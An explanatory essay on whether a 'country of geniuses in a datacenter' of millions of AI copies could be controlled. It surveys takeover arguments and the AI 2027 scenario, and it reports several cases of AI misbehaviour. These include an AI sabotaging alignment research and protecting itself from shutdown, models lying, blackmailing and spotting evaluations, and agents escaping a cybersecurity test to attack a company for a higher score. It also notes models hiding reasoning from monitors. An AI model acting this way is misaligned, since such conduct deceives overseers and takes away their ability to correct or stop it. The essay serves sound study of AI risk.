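# Could an AI be smarter than any human and run as millions of copies, and would people keep control of it?

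## What the scenario claims and what its terms mean

In the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" scenario, a leading AI developer obtains a system in the near future that outperforms the best human experts, and runs millions of copies of it at once. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such a system. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defined the term and dealt mainly with the benefits. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, repeats that definition word for word and turns to the dangers.

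Amodei describes a system he calls "powerful AI". In "pure intelligence" it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, so it could prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels. It can use everything a person working remotely can, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can carry out tasks that take days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained the system can run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except when it has to wait for an experiment or slower software. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially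 trained for particular jobs.

The figures are loose. Later in the same essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, mentions AI systems that operate "hundreds of times faster" than humans, and then settles on ten cognitive actions for every human one. The exact figures matter little, because a few million expert workers at ten times human speed would have far more capacity than any research organisation in history, provided their work adds up the way people's work does. It matters more that the definition makes separate claims about how capable the system is and how many copies of it run, and neither claim implies the other.

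### Models, copies and what they cost

People expect that an AI could run as millions of copies because a trained AI model is a computer file, which can be copied. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a modern network has billions or trillions of them, according to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the network, scores the output, adjusts the weights to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting file of weights is the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions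 of dollars.

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. A language model handles text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The computer runs the tokens so far through the network, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so developers measure a model's output in tokens and usually charge by the token. Compute means both the hardware that does this work and the number of operations it performs.

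A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Each copy has its own task and its own memory of what has happened so far, but all copies use the same weights. Duplicating the file that holds the weights costs almost nothing. The main expense is the chips, memory and electricity that each copy uses while it works, so a developer who has the weights but no free computers can't run any copies. Millions of copies are plausible because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Training a leading model occupies a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months. When training ends, the cluster is free, and each copy needs only a tiny fraction of it.

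A new copy also needs no training of its own. A human scientist takes some twenty-five years to raise and educate, and nobody can transfer the result to the next one. A model's learning is stored in its weights, so copying the file that holds them copies all of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, extends the point to whatever a copy has learned since it started work, because a computer can duplicate a program's memory as exactly as its code. An operator could therefore take a copy that has spent a week on a problem, make a thousand copies that all have the memory of that week, halt them, and resume or restore any of them later. Copies with the same weights could also pool what they learn afterwards by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each.

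Running costs are also falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3, which together cut the cost of computing for a fixed piece of AI work by at least a factor of 4 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. The estimate applies to work that today's systems can do. More advanced systems might each need much more compute, as the researchers point out, and that would reduce the number of copies that could run.

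### Better, faster or more

"Smarter than any human" can mean several things. The usual distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide from an online reading group on the book, compares these to three ways of being a better baker, which are baking better cakes, baking a cake faster, and baking more cakes.

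The three forms suit different tasks. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel will find it only a bit sooner than one. A collective works best when a task breaks into parts that many workers can do at once, but a larger collective has to spend more effort on communication. A mind of higher quality could do tasks that humans cannot do in practice however long they try, much as most human intellectual work is beyond other animals. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually bring about the other two, so all three could do the same things over a long enough period, and the differences matter most in the short run.

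Amodei's definition includes all three forms of superintelligence, but to very different degrees. The AI would work 10 to 100 times faster than humans and run as millions of copies. In quality, it would be better than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which is a step beyond the top of the human range but far smaller than the gap between people and other animals. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence. Their minimum is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. They also allow that such a system may be a collective of millions of instances. The country of geniuses might therefore meet their standard as a whole even if no single copy came close to meeting it.

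### Where the idea came from

The claim that an AI could be smarter than any human is the older half of the scenario. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, wrote that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of such arguments. I. J. Good (1962), a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, suggested that people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it was built, and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

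Good's *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966) gave the argument its lasting form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The term now means a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, with years of advances made in months or less. Good also thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

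Good's argument needs only one machine. The idea of running many copies came later, and at first it was about brain emulations, which are software models detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a human brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that because their owners could copy emulations freely and run them at increased speed, emulations might quickly outnumber humans and do almost any job more cheaply. An employer could save an emulation's state at its moment of peak alertness, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. Every copy would begin with the motives and loyalties of the saved original. None of this requires the software to have started as a brain, and Shulman applied the argument about copying to intelligent programs in general in a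 January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. In 2022 the writer Holden Karnofsky applied it to trained AI models in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, arguing that systems with only human-level ability could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Amodei's country of geniuses combines the superhuman ability in Good's argument with the large number of copies in Shulman's.

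### Control, and three questions about "stable"

Control over an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Loss of control is a state in which people no longer have this ability and have no clear way to regain it.

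The *International AI Safety Report* also includes the last condition in its definition, but not everyone does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared the definitions in use and found no common one; the EU code's, for instance, does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The condition is worth keeping because without it the term would cover everything from a nuisance to the end of human government. As *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes, even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails would technically be a case of loss of control. An irreversible loss can still be gradual. *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which can build up as people come to depend on AI systems and stop taking part in decisions they used to make.

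Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, people could lose control of their food supply, for example, because AI disrupted it, even if no AI system gained control of anything. The country of geniuses raises a narrower problem, but their observation that control is always relative to who holds it applies there too. A developer's engineers might be able to stop every copy at will when no court, parliament or rival company could. People would then have kept control, but only a few hundred employees would hold it.

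Control is also separate from alignment, the degree to which a system's aims are those its developers intended. People might be able to control a badly aligned system, at least for a time, and might have no way to stop a well-aligned one even while it did exactly what its developers hoped.

Discussions of whether the scenario would be stable can concern how long three things would last: the system's level of ability, people's control over it, and the developer's lead over its rivals. On ability, Salamon, in a talk on joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, described brain emulation as "not a stable resting point". Good's argument gives reason to doubt that a country of geniuses would be stable either, since geniuses can do AI research. Genewein and colleagues also think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least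 if one counts collectives. Control might weaken over time if engineers had a firm hold on the system in its first month but had handed it most of their work by its third year. As for the developer's lead, Shulman reckoned that if economies came to double in a matter of weeks, a large productivity advantage could soon give a single nation a preponderance of economic and military power. But if rivals could build an equal system within a few months, there would be several countries of geniuses under different owners.

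Almost any combination of answers is possible. Rivals might catch up while each company keeps control of its own copies, or people might lose control even if AI ability levels off. But the answers affect one another. If ability improves quickly, safeguards that worked on one version may fail on the next, and a lead of a few months may become too large for anyone to close.

There are three competing views of the scenario. The first, for which Karnofsky gave an early argument, is that people would lose control of such a system. Amodei thinks the danger is serious but that people can keep control if developers and governments act in time. Sceptics doubt that ability and numbers would bring power, because so much of what happens in the world depends on other things. The disagreement is over five questions: whether one system can be both better than the best people and cheap enough to run by the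 million; how much a million copies could do that one could not; whether the copies would share aims and act together; whether ability would stop just above the human level; and whether anyone outside the developer could stop the system or check the company that owns it.

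## The case that people would lose control

Holden Karnofsky wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* for readers who find the idea of AI systems at war with humanity comical. He argues that hundreds of millions of AIs about as capable as people could defeat humanity if they had a common aim. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Other writers on the danger had mostly imagined a superintelligence, and Karnofsky thinks they have a point, but his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

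His argument on Cold Takes comes down to six premises. The word in brackets marks what each one is about.

1. (Ability) A developer trains an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do from a computer. Karnofsky supposes that this happens around 2036.
2. (Number) Training takes so much more computing power than running that the developer can use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
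3. (Number) The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already have. Their population could reach billions.
4. (Aims) The AIs aim to disempower humanity, and they coordinate with one another to do it.
5. (Physical access) They obtain property and servers that people can't shut down, and they act in the physical world through human allies and through machines that they operate.
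6. (Number and physical access) A population with human skills, and with numbers and resources comparable to humanity's, could build up enough military strength to win.

Several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. A large error in this count would weaken the argument only a little, because under the third premise, the number of copies can grow.

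Many people doubt that software could take control without a body, but Karnofsky argues that internet access could be enough. He compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which he thinks would be alarming. He also expects people to provide most of the physical access, because AIs would be profitable and companies and governments would use them throughout the economy, in some cases to operate robots and weapons. Meanwhile, he expects the AIs to mostly behave well, much as a population that is ready to revolt avoids isolated attacks it would lose. He grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere out of reach.

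Karnofsky thinks running only a few human-level AIs might be even more dangerous, because a single AI that got free could copy itself onto all the computing power that nobody else was using for AI. He isn't reassured that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, because if the AIs sided with each other, the total on each side would be what mattered. He expects warning signs, but points out that in revolutions people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. One reader objected that almost everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover, which isn't true of most civil wars, but admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is patchy.

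### Whether the argument needs so many copies

One critic of the essay found an AI takeover plausible but thought the hundreds of millions of copies would do little to bring it about. Large numbers of workers are hard to use. A trading firm manager who suddenly received a thousand or a million new staff would need job descriptions and a chain of command before they could help. Turning inventions into products also takes prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and sales, and physical processes limit how fast much of that work can go.

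The critic thought that rivalry between states would matter more. A government that feared a rival's monopoly on human-level AI would probably build research sites with their own power supply and protection against attack. Such a site would already be the secure base that the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario have to acquire. People would have built it and handed it over for their own reasons, and the AIs inside wouldn't need to number in the hundreds of millions to use it.

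This is a good point about physical access, but it changes what the argument can prove. In Karnofsky's argument, AIs no smarter than people could match all people combined because there would be so many of them. A few thousand human-level AIs inside a military site would be more like a faction of officers planning a coup, who could gravely threaten one country but would not obviously threaten every country at once. To defeat humanity in the critic's version, the AIs would need either to control very powerful weapons already or to become much more capable. The critic also conceded that the management problem might shrink, since research may divide easily into separate tasks and more capable AIs could supervise the rest.

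### A better mind instead of more minds

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that bring them into conflict with people. They expect a superintelligence to win such a conflict easily because it would think better than people do, much as modern chess programs reliably beat the best human players.

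According to Hiscott (2025), *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Malo Bourgon, of the same institute, said in a statement for the US Senate that loss of control will result if developers build smarter-than-human AI "with anything like our current technical understanding". The claim is therefore about present methods, and a much better science of alignment could make it false.

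In chess, enough skill can outweigh numbers. A hundred grandmasters consulting with each other would still lose to a single copy of a good program. But chess players start with equal pieces and can both see the whole board. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with the factories, the armies and the power stations, and the AI would have to make up the difference by thinking better. A strong chess player can still beat a weaker one after giving up a knight, but not after giving up nearly every piece. Nobody knows which handicap is closer to the one an AI would face.

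The book illustrates the argument with a story about an AI called Sable, built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable is a single mind that thinks across hundreds of thousands of chips at once, which no current system can do. The video channel AI in Context retold the story with a Sable more like today's language models. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* explains that the new Sable reasons in ordinary tokens and runs as many separate copies, because a dangerous scenario needn't involve a major breakthrough in design. An online note accompanying the book, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains that the story deliberately follows an especially slow and comprehensible path, and that Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence directly.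 The story still works with these changes, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one technical detail. But the writers chose the ending each time, so the story isn't evidence that the ending is likely.

### What each argument proves without the other

If copies turn out to be expensive, or a million of them can't work together, Karnofsky's argument fails because it depends on large numbers of human-level minds. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is unaffected, as long as one mind can become good enough. If AI ability instead levels off around that of the best human experts, the chess comparison no longer applies, since no Nobel laureate could defeat the rest of the world alone. Karnofsky's argument still holds in that case, because the population of AIs would be just as large. Rejecting both arguments on the basis of ability and number therefore requires showing that AIs will be neither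 much smarter than people nor very numerous.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" is closer to Karnofsky's scenario. If speed and number simply multiply, five million copies running at fifty times human speed would do as much work as 250 million people. Each copy would also be more capable than Karnofsky assumed. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies only if these AIs become or build something far beyond the human range.

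The two arguments also assume different things about the AIs' aims. Karnofsky's argument requires a vast number of AIs to want the same thing and act on it together, while Yudkowsky and Soares's requires only one sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals. Both arguments fail if developers can reliably give AIs the aims they intend.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which many copies of an AI do the research that produces a smarter one. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. They and their colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses each new model for AI research.

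| System | Date in the story | Copies | Speed of each copy | Pace of algorithmic progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | early 2027 | thousands | not given | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 times human | 4 times |
| Agent-3 | June 2027 | 250,000 | not given | 10 times |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | about 50 times human | about 50 times |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | not given | not given |

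At first, the gains in the last column are small for such a large workforce. In March the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, but progress is only four times faster because research also needs good judgement about which experiments to run and enough computing power to run them. By June the authors say that OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", so they don't think Amodei's phrase requires millions of copies. In September the quality of the copies becomes more important than their number, as a single copy of Agent-4, running at human speed, is already better at AI research than any person.

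AI 2027 also describes how the AI's aims go wrong, which Karnofsky left out. OpenBrain has a document setting out how its models should behave, but it can't write those rules directly into their weights. It trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the process can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever aims produced the best scores. It pursues AI research, knowledge and influence, and it avoids being shut down. Individual copies don't resist being switched off, since that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective protects itself, much as a company keeps going when employees leave.

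OpenBrain notices the problem when Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and tools that read Agent-4's internal activity raise alarms. But each alarm might be false, and a Chinese rival that stole Agent-2's weights is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, the US government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, and in October 2027 the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's, and officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any real chance of controlling their future.

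People lose control that month without a battle, while the economy is booming and most of them are pleased with their new assistants. In 2028 they still formally approve the important decisions, while AI-run factories and robots multiply. The AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, more than two years after people lost the ability to correct the system.

Agent-4 never tries to escape, which sets the story apart from many earlier ones. Lifland explains this choice in episode 50 of the AI research podcast AXRP (2026). Most of the world's AI chips belong to the leading companies, so an AI that left would have far less computing power than the AIs that stayed, and it might get caught. An AI that stays can influence the company's decisions and then the government's. The developer's own datacentre serves as the secure base that Karnofsky's AIs have to acquire.

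In a second ending, the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, and people keep control. The writers aren't very reassured by this ending. Lifland recalls on AXRP that they tried for some time to write a version in which people had more than a few months to solve alignment, but couldn't come up with international politics that seemed realistic.

### What the authors have changed

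When they published, the authors considered the title date, 2027, the single most likely year for AI of this kind, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They now track a milestone they call the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for it had slipped to late 2029 by the end of 2025 and then moved earlier, to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

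By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after the scenario's date of March. They also list some predictions that were wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had not risen as they expected, at least on the survey they had chosen. Their model now gives lower odds to very fast jumps from automated coding to superintelligence, because a company has to retrain its systems before it can benefit from better algorithms. Their forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress.

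The assumption of a single clear leader has held up worst. When the authors began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that would continue. Lifland now expects a close race between several companies, which could make the outcome better or worse. Several strong companies might check each other's power, and their AIs could help watch for rogue systems, but the companies would be racing each other as well as China.

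The forecasters have meanwhile turned to giving advice. In July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever.

All these checks concern the speed of AI progress. Even if progress in programming matched the scenario month for month, that would not show whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

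### Whether the AIs would share a hostile aim

The most serious objection to Karnofsky's argument is that he assumes AIs would be hostile without showing why. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow them, and leaves the reason for other essays. His argument therefore covers only what AIs could do if they tried. Several of his readers asked why AIs would work together at all. People have very different goals, so AIs built for different purposes might too. Even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems could stop them from cooperating, and competition between them might give people time to react.

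Karnofsky replied that the question lay outside the essay and had no clear answer. He thought it at least reasonably likely that AIs made in very similar ways would have many goals in common and would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. Kokotajlo goes further, telling Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of one to three leading AIs, there are "basically 10 minds" making almost every decision. This is a fair answer to the point about diversity, at least for copies that share the same weights. But a shared aim need not be hostile, since copies of a well-aligned model would have one too.

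Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that an AI would have a hostile aim, but a review in Lawfare finds their thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question deserves more attention than it gets, because if weaker systems fail visibly first, people may learn enough to change course. *AI 2027* describes people carrying on despite such failures, but it assumes that the evidence is ambiguous and a rival is two months behind. With clearer evidence or a bigger lead, the vote to carry on could have gone the other way.

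The *AI 2027* team acknowledges that little supports its account of Agent-4's aims. They had numerical models for computing power and the speed of research, but nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland says on the AXRP podcast that misalignment was the team's median view before they started, and he calls himself "generally confused" about the chance that alignment will go well. He puts the probability of the particular goals they gave the AI at perhaps 10 or 20%. The story also depends heavily on the technical assumption that Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* says that if the AIs that first automate AI research still do most of their thinking in honest English, people would find misalignment much easier to notice, and the whole story would be more optimistic.

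Karnofsky's best reply is that very few things could end human civilisation if they "tried", so anyone about to build one should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous. That is a strong reason for caution while nobody can verify an AI's aims. But it doesn't establish how likely those aims are to be hostile, and people who share the worry differ widely on that. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). That is a much weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky and Soares make about the default outcome, and it can be true even if nobody shows that training is likely to produce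 hostile aims.

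## The case that control can be kept if developers act in time

Amodei agrees with Karnofsky about what such AIs could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He thinks its lack of a body would hardly protect anyone, for much the same reasons Karnofsky gave. But he doesn't think such a system would turn against people by default. He thinks that depends on how developers train it and what governments require of them, and that the odds are good if both act decisively. Many leading developers hold some version of this view.

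To convey the danger, Amodei asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027. The adviser would want to know whether they were hostile. Even if the geniuses followed orders, terrorists might hire a few of them, or a dictator or company that controlled them might use them to dominate everyone else. A peaceful country of geniuses could still put huge numbers of people out of work, and its inventions could destabilise societies in unforeseen ways. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would call this the most serious threat in a century, "possibly ever". The question of control, though, depends on how likely the geniuses are to be hostile.

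### Why Amodei thinks AIs need not seek power

In tests, AI models have lied, cheated and attempted blackmail. Amodei thinks this evidence has already refuted the view, held by some people, that AIs can't turn on anyone because developers train them to do as they are told.

He spends longer on the opposite claim, that powerful AIs will inevitably seek power. According to this argument, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and having more power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns either to like power or to reason in a way that leads to power whatever the task. It then treats the real world as one more task and takes power at people's expense.

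Amodei objects that pessimists treat a loose argument about incentives as a proof. Predictions about what a model will learn from millions of training tasks have often turned out wrong. He also thinks the argument rests on an unstated assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Researchers at Anthropic have found that models are more complicated than that. A language model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", along the way. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas instead of giving the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model needn't derive its methods from the goal alone.

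The risk Amodei accepts doesn't depend on a theory about power. In his view, models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to work on longer tasks, and some of those will be destructive. A model might pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction. It might conclude that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate everyone else. It might have a power-hungry personality, as some people do. Amodei thinks training can go wrong in so many ways that the risk is real, though he gives no probability and doesn't claim that any particular one of these stories will come true.

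He also explains the weakness of two common reassurances: that companies test their models before release, and that rival AIs will keep each other in check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, identified some of its safety evaluations as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it no longer identified the situation as a test, it behaved worse. Like Karnofsky, he doesn't count on rival AIs, because companies use similar training methods and the same flaw could affect most of their models at once.

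### Whether any capable system would seek power

Critics of the essay replied that Amodei had answered the wrong argument. They think the danger comes from pursuing goals effectively and has little to do with how today's models think. Money, allies and freedom from interference help with almost any large aim, as in business, war and computer security. A system that is good enough at planning will therefore find plans that include getting them, whatever character it took from its training data. A system that never finds such plans will be too weak for what its makers want, and someone else can build a stronger one that does. On this argument, studies of current personas reveal little about a country of geniuses, because current models aren't yet powerful enough for the problem to show.

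Amodei's defenders answer that a system can identify an incentive without acting on it. A programming model might infer that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing a piece of software. But training has shaped it to focus on code when someone asks for code, and nothing in that training makes it act on the inference. Similarly, many capable people know that power would help them get what they want but don't devote their lives to getting it. Experts in most fields also tend to recognise what to do in a situation instead of calculating everything from a goal, and language models seem to work largely in this way.

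This reply is enough to refute the claim of inevitability. It is most convincing for jobs like programming, where seizing power would be a roundabout way to finish the task. But a country of geniuses would also get jobs such as running a company or fighting a cyberwar. Much of that work consists of gaining resources and beating opponents, so training could hardly avoid teaching the habit. The reply also doesn't address the risk that another developer will build a more ruthless system. Even if Anthropic shapes the character of its own models well, Amodei's case still depends on rules that bind everyone else.

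### Why plan for 50 million geniuses?

Another critic found the size of the imagined country suspiciously convenient. Humanity might plausibly meet the challenge of fifty million geniuses working at ten times human speed, but not that of fifty trillion far smarter minds, each running ten thousand times as fast as a person. If AI can get that far, it seems odd to plan for the one stage at which humans and AI look evenly matched.

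Other readers answered that the larger population would probably grow out of the smaller one, and that the numbers roughly match the hardware companies already plan to build, so they aren't arbitrary. If people lose control of the smaller population, it won't matter whether they could have handled the larger one. But if it cooperates, they will have millions of capable helpers when they decide whether to allow anything larger. This is a good reason to start with 50 million geniuses, but the safeguards would then have to keep working on whatever those geniuses built. A system that improved itself quickly enough might also skip that stage.

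### The safeguards he proposes

Amodei begins with training. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a long document, called a constitution, that explains values and the reasons behind them rather than only listing rules. If a model will adopt some persona regardless, the developer can train it toward a good one. In January 2026, Amodei thought Anthropic could feasibly have a Claude model by the end of the year that almost never went against the spirit of the constitution.

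That might fail in situations nobody has tested, so Amodei also wants researchers to look inside the models and work out what their weights compute, a field called interpretability. Researchers can now identify tens of millions of patterns in Claude that correspond to concepts people understand, and they use such methods to check new models for signs of deception. He compares looking inside a model to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that will break next month.

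His other two safeguards were for companies to monitor their models in use and publish the problems they found, and for governments to pass laws that started with transparency and became stricter if the evidence of danger grew. He worried most about the least responsible companies, which were also lobbying hardest against regulation.

In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw room only for "a slight moderation" of the pace, which democracies could manage if they first held authoritarian states back for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

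One reader noticed that Amodei wouldn't let pessimists predict from general principles that AI will seek power, yet he predicted from general principles that governments would never agree to slow down. Training a powerful model takes so many chips that inspectors might well be able to police an agreement. Another reader expected developers to find ways to hide the work, and doubted that a slowdown could hold for more than five to ten years. But even five years would be far more than the slight moderation Amodei had in mind.

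### What changed in the summer of 2026

Amodei's position changed within months. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves slowly, while AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models and warned that "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

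In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score. OpenAI paused some of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had long favoured speed, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the end of the month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

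### Pachocki's warning

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote on 6 September that he expected AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within a few years and was concerned that nobody was prepared for the consequences. Like Amodei, he thinks developers grow these systems more than they design them, so they can't assume that a model shares human principles. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles such as honesty when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run because a very capable system will keep encountering situations that its training never covered, and it has to behave well in them even if it detects that nobody is watching.

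Pachocki finds weaknesses in both of the main training methods. Developers can reward good behaviour while a model learns to achieve goals, but the model may not behave well in situations the training left out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obeyed a limit against manipulating people but broke others. Developers can also build on the decent characters in human writing, much as Amodei hopes to do. Pachocki warns that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model with good-sounding thoughts to bend them into excuses for whatever achieves the objective. This is a practical version of the critics' argument about goals, since the training that makes a model most capable may wear away even a real good persona.

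Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training generalises, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring. It mainly reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning written out as the model works. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. He hopes to improve monitoring by also reading a network's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

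He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep increasing the computing power used in training at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share minimum safety standards. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. He also says OpenAI will hold back on its own when it needs to.

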